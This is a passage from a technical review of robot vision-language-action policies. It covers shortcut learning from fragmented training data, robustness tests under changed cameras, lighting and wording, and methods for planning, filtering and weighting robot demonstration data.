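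The team also tried swapping target objects between the two sub-datasets' images. Software cut the target out of each frame, filled in the background and pasted in the other target. In a second real-robot test, π0 had learned to move a banana over a yellow tablecloth, filmed by the left camera, and a watermelon on a bare table, filmed by the right. Swapping the objects lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25. In SIMPLER, it lowered the degree only from 1.0 to 0.68, so most of the problem remained. The paper gives no success rates for these tests, so we know only that the robot went for the right object more often.

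None of these experiments used more than a few hundred trajectories, and Xing and colleagues didn't augment the whole pool. *OXE-AugE* (2025) has since applied similar augmentation on a much larger scale, redrawing the robots in 16 Open X-Embodiment datasets as nine other robots to produce over four million trajectories. This weakens the link between robot body and task. But it doesn't change the scenes, so any correlation between a particular kitchen and a task remains.

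### When the image makes the instruction redundant

Small artificial datasets can show that fragmentation causes shortcuts, but not how much policies trained on real pooled data rely on these shortcuts. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines this reliance by comparing a VLA trained without instructions to the same model trained normally.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
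|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SIMPLER, after training on BridgeData V2 and RT-1 | 55.2% | near 0% |

In most of these benchmarks, each scene has only one task, so a policy can score well without using the instruction. LIBERO-Goal is the exception, because it uses the same scene for several tasks. A high score on the other LIBERO suites is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

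Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound. Let ℓ be the instruction, a the action and v the image. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the policy has the image, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If the image almost determines the instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero, so learning to use the instruction hardly lowers the training loss. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derived the same result earlier.

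The evidence from real pooled data is more mixed. On BridgeData V2 and RT-1, the model trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with them. The first loss is over 60% higher, so the instructions carried useful information, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable. The model without instructions failed in SIMPLER, which is unsurprising because it had to guess which task to do. The model trained normally on the same data succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, so it can't have been ignoring its instructions altogether.

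*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested several normally trained VLAs by giving them an empty instruction while keeping the scene the same. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 96% of attempts on LIBERO-Object but only 12% on LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 fell to 31.6% and 5.8%, respectively. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal features with over 99% accuracy, so the information reached the later stages of the network even when it had little effect on the action. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also reports, from 21,350 episodes, that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction where the layout of the objects predicts the task.

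*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) is less pessimistic. It found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, react strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to direction words. They react much less to rephrasing or to the name of a missing object. An instruction that names a missing object would make a person stop and ask, but a policy that relies mainly on the scene can carry on as usual.

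*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a language-based shortcut. In its training data, the red object was always at the bottom, so the word "red" went with a downward motion. Recombining colours and positions produced large differences in how often policies chose the right object, which suggests that they had associated the word with the movement as well as the colour.

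### The same data, different models

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with more models and found that not every policy trained on the same fragmented data takes shortcuts. This suggests that fragmentation alone doesn't cause them. The results below are for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs.

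| Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Attempted the other task when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0, but it never took the shortcut. Replacing its vision-language model with an older version, without changing the data or the rest of the design, made it take the shortcut in almost half of the attempts. A stronger vision-language model didn't necessarily help, since the one with the best scores on standard benchmarks produced a policy that rarely succeeded and often took the shortcut.

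Gerigk and colleagues also studied how three of the networks arrive at an action, by blocking information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In all three, the image pushed the early layers towards the task associated with that viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction then pushed the later layers back towards the right task, but this correction was weak in π0. So a policy can detect which sub-dataset a scene resembles without acting on it.

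Pretraining made a difference too. In a second simulated test, the background colour predicted which way to move a block. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but the same model without its pretraining on robot actions always did. This fits a rival explanation in *APT* (2026), which attributes the problem to the starting point of training as well as the data. When the action-generating part of a VLA starts from random values, the easiest policy for it to learn uses only images, and the training loss then does little to move it beyond that policy. But π0 also had robot pretraining and took the shortcut every time, so pretraining doesn't guarantee protection.

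SmolVLA can also rely on shortcuts. On a real two-armed robot, it had to place a cup on the left or the right, and in training the cup's colour predicted the side. With the colours swapped, it never followed this shortcut. When a blue towel in the background also predicted the side, it followed the shortcut in 11 of 40 attempts, and the version with the older vision-language model did so in all 40. Two irrelevant cues that agree evidently mislead a policy more than one does, and real laboratories differ in far more than two ways.

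Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the viewpoint test with another VLA in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. It never succeeded with the views swapped, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. A version trained to keep features of the task separate from features of the scene's appearance succeeded 58% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 0.05, though it also used additional, altered training data. Gerigk and colleagues used the same demonstrations and changed only the training method, making it harder for the network to identify the task from the image. This raised π0's success rate from 0% to 48%. The main finding of Xing and colleagues has therefore held up well in replication, but while fragmented data makes a shortcut available, whether a policy learns it depends on the model and how it was trained.

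Xing and colleagues couldn't say which shortcuts policies learn from Open X-Embodiment. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) answer a narrower question about which parts of an instruction policies tend to follow. They fine-tuned six policies on simulated data in which, for example, stars were always blue and cups always red. Then they asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were on the table. When π0.5 followed either cue, it followed colour about 79% of the time. Colour had the most influence, or tied for the most, in all six policies, while the verb and the size usually had the least. The researchers created these correlations on purpose, with 300 demonstrations for each pair of factors, so the ranking shows which cues policies tend to prefer rather than which shortcuts they have learned from the large datasets.

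### Failures without a shortcut

Avoiding the shortcut also isn't enough for a policy to succeed. In the LIBERO viewpoint test, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of attempts. As Xing and colleagues made their training data more varied, policies stopped going to the wrong place before they learned to succeed at the right one. A policy may select the right bowl and still misjudge its position from an unfamiliar angle.

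A different kind of shortcut may also contribute to brittleness. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, found that policies often infer the camera's position from a static background. This fails when the camera moves or when the table and walls move relative to the robot. Supplying the camera's position as an extra input restored performance. Because the policy needs to know where the camera is, weakening the link between scene and task wouldn't be enough. The policy would also need another source for that information.

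Grant and colleagues propose that policies are brittle because they replay movements towards fixed coordinates. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it back into the model while the robot faced another scene with a different instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording, and the arm went to the old location in all 50 attempts.

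This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers overwrote the activity in the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's actions, so the new scene had little chance to affect the movement. Without the inserted activity, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

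## Which ordinary changes still break these policies?

Researchers test robustness to ordinary changes in two ways that are easy to confuse. In simulation, they usually fine-tune a policy on a small, uniform set of demonstrations and then alter the test scenes. This measures how robust the policy is after narrow training, whatever it learned before. On real robots, they can put a policy trained on DROID or a similar dataset in an unfamiliar room and give it a task without further training. This measures how much the broad data helps. A policy could fail the simulated test because fine-tuning erased what it had learned from a million varied trajectories, but the same policy might work well in an unfamiliar kitchen if it hadn't been fine-tuned.

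### Altered versions of LIBERO

Most of these simulated tests alter LIBERO, whose four main suites contain 40 tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks with objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore score over 90% largely by repeating memorised movements.

LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, makes larger changes, one kind at a time. It moves the external camera up to twice as far away, swings it around the scene or turns it by 2 to 10 degrees. Other variants start the arm with different joint angles, change the lights or textures, degrade the images, add or move objects, or use instructions rewritten by a language model. *DIVA* (2026) lists 1,076 to 1,601 altered tasks for each kind of change. With that many attempts, chance alone can account for differences of up to about four percentage points.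 The official rules allow policies to train only on LIBERO's standard demonstrations.

The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, which had the best overall score among the models Fei and colleagues first tested, with some high scores from 2026. These come from four papers:

- *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot sees.
- *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model with no large-scale robot pretraining.
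- *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates a planner that reads the instruction from the part that moves the arm.
- *RoboSeed* tests a model built on a vision-language model with four billion parameters.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | High score from 2026 | Source of the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 69.7% | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
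| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 96.2% | *ΔWAM* |
| Wording | 79.5% | 91.2% | *ΔWAM* |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 98.3% | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% | *RoboSeed* |
| Image noise and blur | 75.8% | 88.1% | *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* |
| Extra or moved objects | 74.2% | 82.1% | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |

With nothing changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of attempts, the ΔWAM model in 98.2%, the RoboSeed model in 96.75% and the decoupled model in 88.6%.

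Policies have improved most at handling changes to the arm's starting pose. Such changes cut some 2025 models' success rates to below 10%, but the ΔWAM model now loses only two points. It was trained on the official demonstrations without large-scale robot pretraining, so the gain didn't depend on more varied robot data.

Moving the camera still lowers scores sharply, and it is the hardest of the seven changes for two of the four models from 2026. The ΔWAM model drops to 60.9%, while the best rival in its comparison reaches about 76%. The decoupled model falls from 88.6% to 9.8%, although rewording the instructions doesn't affect it. The other two models do slightly worse from a new starting pose than with the camera moved. The model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* scores 66.0% from a new pose and 69.7% with the camera moved, and the RoboSeed model scores 60.8% and 65.7%.

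Even a score of 60% or 70% may overstate how well a policy handles the new view, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera and many policies also have a wrist camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 10.4%, compared with 56.4% with it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A policy can therefore pass many of the moved-camera tests by relying on its wrist camera.

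The wrist camera also helps with lighting, because its close-up view changes less than the external camera's wide view. OpenVLA uses only the external camera, and its success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting in Fei and colleagues' first round of tests.

### Blurred images, moved objects and new wording

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger losses from some of the same changes. They tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, making 93,800 attempts in total. The success rate of the best model, π0.5, fell from 97.0% to an average of 62.7%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, leaving the models with a third of their normal success rate on average. They kept 48% of it with delayed commands and 78% with an extra object on the table. π0.5 kept 77% of its normal success rate when the brightness changed, but only 34%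 under motion blur.

Part of these losses may come from the test setup. One of the seven models, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its normal success under mild, medium and strong motion blur. If the blur were the only cause, stronger blur should have done more harm. The order of difficulty is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

LIBERO-Plus combines extra objects and moved objects in one score, but they have different effects. For five of the ten models in Fei and colleagues' first tests, adding unfamiliar objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it a lot. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when the target was moved more than about 0.2 simulator length units, and π0.5 when it was moved more than about 0.4. The arm kept reaching for the usual place, even when there was nothing to grasp. These results are from 2025, and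 the table suggests that newer policies do better on the milder shifts in LIBERO-Plus.

Rewording the instruction lowers success less than most changes do, but partly because some policies make little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction and the goal to another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the original object.

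Yet ignoring the text can't be the whole explanation, because adding text would not affect a policy that ignored it. When Chen and colleagues added competing text to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, kept less than 2% of their normal success even with the mildest version. The other five models kept between 60% and 73%.

### Several changes at once

Fei and colleagues also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 attempts per test. If two changes A and B act independently, each removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present:

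success with both = (success with A × success with B) / success with neither

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of attempts normally, 60% with the camera moved and 45% with noisy images. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed in 30% of attempts with both. Fei and colleagues found that when changes were combined, policies consistently did worse than independence would predict. In Xie and colleagues' simulated tasks, however, most pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change alone, which would mean 45% in this example. The two studies used different policies and changes, so perhaps neither pattern holds in general.

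*X2Real* changes more conditions at once. It trains policies on demonstrations recorded in a virtual green-screen booth. Its generalization tasks then vary the background, lighting, objects, wording, gripper, camera and table height together, while its other tasks vary fewer of these. The 20-point drop mentioned earlier is the average across all tasks for the strongest of the four policies. For a model trained only on real data, scores in this simulator correlated with real-robot scores at 0.84, so such drops are probably relevant to real use.

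### Does narrow fine-tuning erase robustness?

OpenVLA had trained on images from many laboratories' cameras before researchers fine-tuned it on LIBERO. After fine-tuning, moving the camera cut its success rate from 76.5% to 1.1%. There is no score from before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have made the model less robust to camera changes, or it may never have been robust to them.

Robot pretraining seems to matter surprisingly little on these tests. The ΔWAM model scored 87.8% over all of LIBERO-Plus without large-scale robot pretraining, while π0.5, which had a great deal of it, scored 85.7%. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes its own strong results mainly to the vision-language model it started from. Either narrow fine-tuning removes much of the benefit of robot pretraining, or robot pretraining does little to help with these changes. The scores don't show which, so they are weak evidence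 against broad robot data.

Fine-tuning on more tasks didn't make OpenVLA-OFT policies better at handling a moved camera or a new starting pose. Fei and colleagues compared policies trained separately on each LIBERO suite with one policy trained on all four. The joint policy scored about the same with the camera moved (55.6% against 56.4%) and worse from a new starting pose (21.7% against 31.9%), presumably because the extra tasks added few new viewpoints or poses.

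Fei and colleagues improved the joint policy by training it further on over 20,000 trajectories with much more varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. The paper describes the camera result as 37 points ahead of the next best model, but that is the gain over the joint policy, which scored lower than π0-FAST's 65.1%. The training scenes came from the same automated process as the test scenes, so the experiment shows that a policy can learn to handle a kind of change it has trained on, which is easier than handling a new one.

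Training on local demonstrations need not make a policy less robust if the broad data stays in the training set. Gao and colleagues tested OpenVLA on the carrot and knife tasks before and after they added local demonstrations to its Open X-Embodiment training data. Successes rose from 5 to 8 out of 10 with nothing changed, and from 34 to 62 out of 120 across 24 altered conditions. They didn't test a version fine-tuned on the local demonstrations alone, so the result doesn't show that the broad data protected the policy. They do warn that such fine-tuning risks making a model forget what it learned earlier.

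### Changing one thing at a time on a real arm

The carrot trials described earlier were part of this study by Gao and colleagues. A change can be visual, semantic, behavioural or any mix of the three, which gives seven combinations. The researchers divide these into 22 narrower kinds of change, called axes. The seven combinations cover every possible case for a policy that takes in images and text, but the researchers chose the 22 axes by judgement.

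Each test starts with a base task that people have demonstrated in the test scene, then changes one thing. Gao and colleagues used four base tasks and 55 changes across 13 axes to test OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and an independent reimplementation of π0. All three had already trained on BridgeData V2, and the team trained them further on that dataset plus 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task from the test scene. The results therefore measure robustness when policies train on both broad and local data, and don't show how the policies would do in a room where no one had recorded demonstrations.

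The percentages below combine the paper's results for all four tasks. Most are based on 20 attempts for π0 and 60 for the three policies together.

| Change | π0 | All three policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Height of the work surface | 85% | 62% |
| Colour of the plate | 73% | 69% |
| Colour of the sink | 70% | 53% |
| Distractor objects | 65% | 62% |
| Position of the object | 55% | 53% |
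| Simple rewording | 55% | 47% |
| Object described by its location | 40% | 18% |
| Size or shape of the object | 35% | 23% |
| Camera viewpoint | 25% | 13% |
| A different kind of object | 20% | 18% |
| Typing errors and general knowledge | 20% | 15% |
| Object described by its colour | 15% | 23% |

Changing the camera position is again by far the most damaging of the purely visual changes, though its effect also depends on the task. With the same scene and the same new camera position, π0 put the knife on the plate in all five attempts and the carrot in none.

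Changes in wording did more harm here than in LIBERO-Plus, probably because each scene served two tasks and the policy needed the instruction to choose between them. A stronger model seems able to handle language better. In a second study with a two-armed robot and thousands of hours of demonstrations, Gemini Robotics On-Device handled instructions translated into another language, while a diffusion policy and π0 failed almost completely.

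The researchers made some of the changes indirectly. They recoloured the sink by altering its pixels in each image, and raised the robot instead of lowering the work surface. A real red sink would also reflect light differently, so the sink result may be slightly optimistic. The tests on the Bridge robot didn't cover lighting or the arm's starting pose. For lighting, the nearest real-robot figure is the gap of about 8 points that Xie and colleagues measured.

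### Policies in unfamiliar rooms

Unlike these tests, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) put policies in rooms for which they had no data. It evaluated seven policies trained on DROID, using DROID robots at seven universities. Each evaluator chose the scene and the task, whereas earlier evaluations tried to reproduce the same few scenes in different places, which is difficult with real rooms.

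A central server assigns the evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and says which one did better. The team collected 612 comparisons. To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score θ:

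P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's ability is one point higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies is little help in telling which is better. The resulting ranking matched the one from all 4,284 attempts better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did.

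The robustness findings are encouraging but qualitative. The team reports that these policies can work across varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and that they struggled mostly with tool use, cloth, precise placement and detailed instructions. In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, policies that could do a task often failed at it when the camera moved.

A language model's summary of evaluators' comments on π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest policy, says that it tolerated patterned tables and moderate clutter well but did worse in dim light or when something blocked the wrist camera. These comments suggest which changes to test, but they don't measure the effect of each one. RoboArena has no tests in a familiar room for comparison, and its evaluators change many things between tests. RoboArena acknowledges that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single change.

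*RoboLab* also tests DROID-trained policies without further training, but in realistic simulated scenes. Over 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, π0-FAST in 15.5% and π0 in 5.0%. Even on the simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 29.7%. These low scores reflect unfamiliar tasks and simulated images as well as new scenes, so they don't measure the loss from any one change. Still, they show that training on hundreds of real scenes doesn't yet make a policy dependable in a new one. Fang and colleagues also call performance without local training brittle, although they report that MolmoAct2, trained on a filtered version of DROID, clearly outperforms π0.5 in that setting.

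### The same model with broader data

To find out which changes broad data helps policies handle, researchers need to keep the model fixed, vary the breadth of its pretraining data and score each kind of change separately. O'Neill and colleagues and the Toyota team kept the model fixed but combined several changes in one score. Gao and colleagues made a more detailed comparison between one version of OpenVLA pretrained on BridgeData V2 and another pretrained on a much larger Open X-Embodiment mixture that includes BridgeData V2. Both versions were then trained on local demonstrations of the carrot and knife tasks alongside their pretraining data.

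With nothing changed, each version succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. Across the 24 altered conditions, the Bridge version succeeded in 44 of 120 attempts (37%) and the Open X-Embodiment version in 62 of 120 (52%). That gain is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Because the two versions did equally well under familiar conditions, the broader data seems to have made this policy less brittle, not just better at the tasks.

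The gain was uneven. With distractors and new colours, success rose from 12 to 21 out of 30 attempts. Both versions failed every time when the camera was moved, and each succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts when objects were moved. For changes that affect both the image and the movement, the paper's text reports a significant improvement, from 22% to 48%. But in its detailed results, the Bridge version succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts, or 43%. The 22% matches the success rate of the Open X-Embodiment version before it received local demonstrations.

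This evidence is thin, because each version made only five attempts per condition and the Open X-Embodiment version had more data as well as more varied data. Some of the benefit may also be achievable without data from other robots. Adding questions about web images to the Bridge training raised successes under purely visual changes from 12 to 18 out of 40, compared with 21 for the Open X-Embodiment version.

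*What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, supports the popular view that varied data mainly improves success in familiar conditions, while the model and training method matter most after a shift. Broader data had the opposite effect in Gao and colleagues' comparison. The survey acknowledges that evidence from shifted tests comes mostly from LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus rules require every model to be fine-tuned on the same narrow demonstrations, so the scores reflect differences between models more than the value of varied data.

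The table rates each change by how much broader robot data helps. Paired counts come from Gao and colleagues and show OpenVLA's results with Bridge data first, then with Open X-Embodiment data. "Partial" means success rose but many failures remained, and the rise in any single row could be due to luck. "Not tested" means their comparison did not include the change.

| Change | Gain from broader data | Evidence |
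|---|---|---|
| New room, with the camera on the gripper | Clear | Lin and colleagues' mouse task: score rose from 0.22 to 0.87 between 1 and 32 training environments |
| Another object of a familiar kind | Clear | Same task: 0.22 to 0.93 between 1 and 32 training objects |
| Distractor objects | Partial | 5/10 to 8/10 |
| Background (colour of the sink) | Partial | 3/10 to 6/10 |
| Height of the work surface | Partial | 5/10 to 8/10 |
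| Simple rewording | Partial | 6/10 to 9/10 |
| Two changes at once | Partial | 12/30 to 20/30 |
| Position of the object | Little | 11/20 to 11/20 |
| Size or shape of the object | Little | 1/10 to 0/10 |
| Object described by location, typing errors and general knowledge | Little | 5/20 to 6/20 |
| External camera viewpoint | Little from pooled data, clear from practice with many viewpoints | 0/10 to 0/10; in LIBERO-Plus, 55.6% to 92.8% after training on varied scenes |
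| Robot's starting pose | Not tested | In LIBERO-Plus, 21.7% to 30.3% after training on varied scenes |
| Lighting alone | Not tested | In LIBERO-Plus, 92.7% to 94.9% after training on varied scenes |

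## How should robot data be collected and selected to gain robustness?

Pooled robot data didn't help OpenVLA cope with a moved camera, but training with many viewpoints helped a related policy. The choice of data can therefore matter more than the amount. A team can plan what to vary while recording, remove bad recordings, change how often the policy trains on each source, or alter existing recordings by computer.

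### Planning what to vary

Suppose a kitchen robot has to cope with five objects, five containers, five table heights and five tabletops. Recording every combination takes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 arrangements. Starting from one base arrangement and changing one factor at a time takes 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. With ten demonstrations of each arrangement, that is 170 demonstrations instead of 6,250. The shorter plan only works if the policy can combine values it has never seen together, such as the tall cup on the low table.

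*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie et al., 2024) tested whether policies can do this. It calls the 17-arrangement plan L. Another plan, Stair, also changes one factor at a time but keeps each change instead of returning to the base, so the new object stays when the container changes, and so on. Stair also takes 17 arrangements, but 15 of them combine at least two values that differ from the base, while none of L's do. A third plan, Diagonal, changes every factor at once and covers all the values in five arrangements, but each tabletop then always appears with the same container, which is fragmentation on a small scale.

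In simulation, with two factors of ten values each, all three plans nearly matched the results of full coverage after 20 changes instead of 100. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

The researchers then taught a WidowX arm to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen, varying five factors with four values each. L and Stair each needed 16 arrangements, with ten demonstrations per arrangement. A third set of 160 demonstrations used a single arrangement.

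| Local demonstrations | BridgeData V2 also in training | Unseen pairs of values, same kitchen | Two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arrangement | yes | 22/90 | 1/40 |
| L | no | 28/90 | 11/40 |
| L | yes | 59/90 | 24/40 |
| Stair | no | not tested | 0/40 |
| Stair | yes | not tested | 31/40 |

All the policies succeeded in the base arrangement, so the differences between them mostly reflect robustness. Planned variation and broad data each helped little alone but a lot together. Stair's lead over L in the new kitchens could be due to chance.

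In this study, policies became more brittle when fine-tuning dropped the broad data. Some policies trained on BridgeData V2 first and then only on local demonstrations, while others kept BridgeData V2 in the mixture throughout. Taking L and Stair together, the policies that kept it succeeded in 55 of 80 attempts in the new kitchens, and the others in 36 of 80.

Some combinations were much harder than others. The L policy handled eight of nine new pairings of fork type and table height, but only two of nine new pairings of fork position and table height. Position and height both change how the arm has to reach, so a new pairing can require a grasp the policy has never copied. For factors that interact like this, a team may have to record every combination.

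Planning also requires someone to list the factors in advance and change them by hand, and changing the tabletop may require moving to another room. The main real-robot tests didn't vary the camera position, though the simulated tests did.

### Removing bad recordings

Behaviour cloning copies whatever the person did, including mistakes and pauses. Pauses are a particular problem because the camera image stays almost unchanged while the robot is still, so a policy that has learned to wait in response to a certain image may keep waiting.

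Fang and colleagues say that a substantial share of DROID's episodes contain idle stretches, failed attempts or repetitive instructions. To prepare the data for MolmoAct2, they kept only successful episodes with at least one valid instruction, and within those only stretches of at least a second in which the robot was moving. This left 74,604 episodes and about 17.8 million frames. DROID has roughly 75,000 successful episodes, so the filter discarded very few of them and mostly removed failures and pauses.

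The team also had a vision-language model rewrite instructions across its robot datasets. One older dataset had only 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, and some volunteers had labelled their recordings "Test run". Rewriting roughly doubled the number of distinct instructions, from 71,121 to 146,485.

This kind of cleaning took little work because the DROID team had already published the extra instructions and a list of idle frames. Its effect on robustness is less clear. Rewriting instructions may help a policy handle new wording, but removing episodes can't add new kitchens or camera angles. MolmoAct2's lead over π0.5 doesn't show whether the cleaning improved robustness, since the two models differ in much more than their DROID data.

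Software can find bad demonstrations that nobody has labeled as bad. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) compare how each recorded action would change the policy with how actions from a few good demonstrations would change it, then keep the trajectories that match best. In one simulated test, the method selected from 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, using ten good ones as a guide. Policies trained on its selections beat those trained on earlier methods' selections by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot.

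### Choosing weights with Re-Mix

The developers of RT-X, Octo and OpenVLA set their mixture weights largely by judgement. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, calculate the weights instead, in four steps:

1. Rescale each dataset's actions to the same average and spread, then sort them into bins. Otherwise a dataset can look hard to learn just because its numbers are large.
2. Train a reference policy on the datasets in proportion to their size, and stop before it starts memorising any of them.
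3. Train a second policy while adjusting the weights. Datasets on which it lags furthest behind the reference policy gain weight.
4. Average the weights over that run and use them to train the final policy.

In the third step, the excess loss eᵢ is the second policy's loss on dataset i minus the reference policy's loss. Each weight wᵢ then changes according to

new wᵢ = wᵢ exp(ηeᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(ηeⱼ)

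where η sets the size of the change. An example from Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, shows why the reference policy is needed. Dataset A is so noisy that both policies are stuck at a loss of 0.90. On dataset B, the reference policy has a loss of 0.50 and the second policy 0.60. Weighting by loss alone would favour A, where no policy can improve. The excess loss is 0 for A and 0.10 for B, so B gains weight. If the two start at 50% each and η is 1, B's share rises to 52.5% after one update.

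Hejna and colleagues applied the method to 11 datasets from the RT-X mixture:

| Dataset | In proportion to size | Chosen by people | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| The other seven | 8.1% | 16.4% | 9.3% |

The resulting policies were tested on a WidowX and a Franka robot with new objects, new starting positions, distractors or an unfamiliar motion. Policies trained only on the shared data failed on these robots, so each policy was also trained on a few local demonstrations of other tasks. On average, Re-Mix beat weighting the datasets by size by 38% and human-chosen weights by 32%. These figures appear to be percentage points, and with 40 attempts per policy, luck could explain a difference of about 22 points. Every test involved some change, so the results don't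 show whether the Re-Mix policies lost less performance when conditions changed or were better in all conditions.

The calculated weights halve the Kuka data's share, which is reasonable because the data came from a robot practising by itself. They also raise Toto's share almost fivefold, which is odd. This is probably because Toto's actions have an unusual distribution, and the researchers say that raising a dataset's weight for this reason isn't necessarily desirable. Toto also contains pouring motions similar to the bowl-flipping task in the tests, so part of the gain may have been luck.

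Re-Mix also helps in deciding which data to discard. When the pool was cut to a quarter of its size, policies that used the Re-Mix weights lost 2.5 percentage points, while those that used the human weights lost more than ten.

The main drawback is the need for two extra training runs on all the data. Sima and colleagues reduced this computation by calculating the weights with a policy of only 15 million trainable parameters. Their search took 11 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 192 for a search with a seven-billion-parameter model. On 9,500 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, replacing equal shares with their weights raised average success from 68.4% to 76.2%, and success on the worst type of task from 51.4% to 68.5%. Their version of Re-Mix averaged 74.8%, effectively a tie.

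Neither method can give weight to conditions that are missing from the pool. Both also treat each dataset or task type as a single unit, although one dataset may contain both helpful and harmful demonstrations.

### Scoring individual demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score each demonstration by its estimated effect on whether the robot succeeds. They train a policy, run it about 25 times on the real robot, and record each attempt as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = −1). For every action the robot took, they estimate how much each demonstration had pushed the policy towards it. The score of a demonstration d is then

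score(d) = average over attempts of [R × average influence of d on the actions taken]

A demonstration's influence on an action is calculated from the policy's gradients, which show how the action's probability would change if the demonstration had slightly more weight in training. A demonstration that mostly made actions from failed attempts more likely gets a low score. The team removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrains the policy.

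In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin, and the rest showed picking it up. The researchers then moved the weight inside the bin, a change the camera couldn't see, and this made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. When trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

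Another test involved the kind of shortcut that fragmented data encourages. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf, either sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour, and the policy learned to choose the motion by the colour. Removing the demonstrations that caused the failures raised success from 44% to 84%. Each policy was tested 25 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

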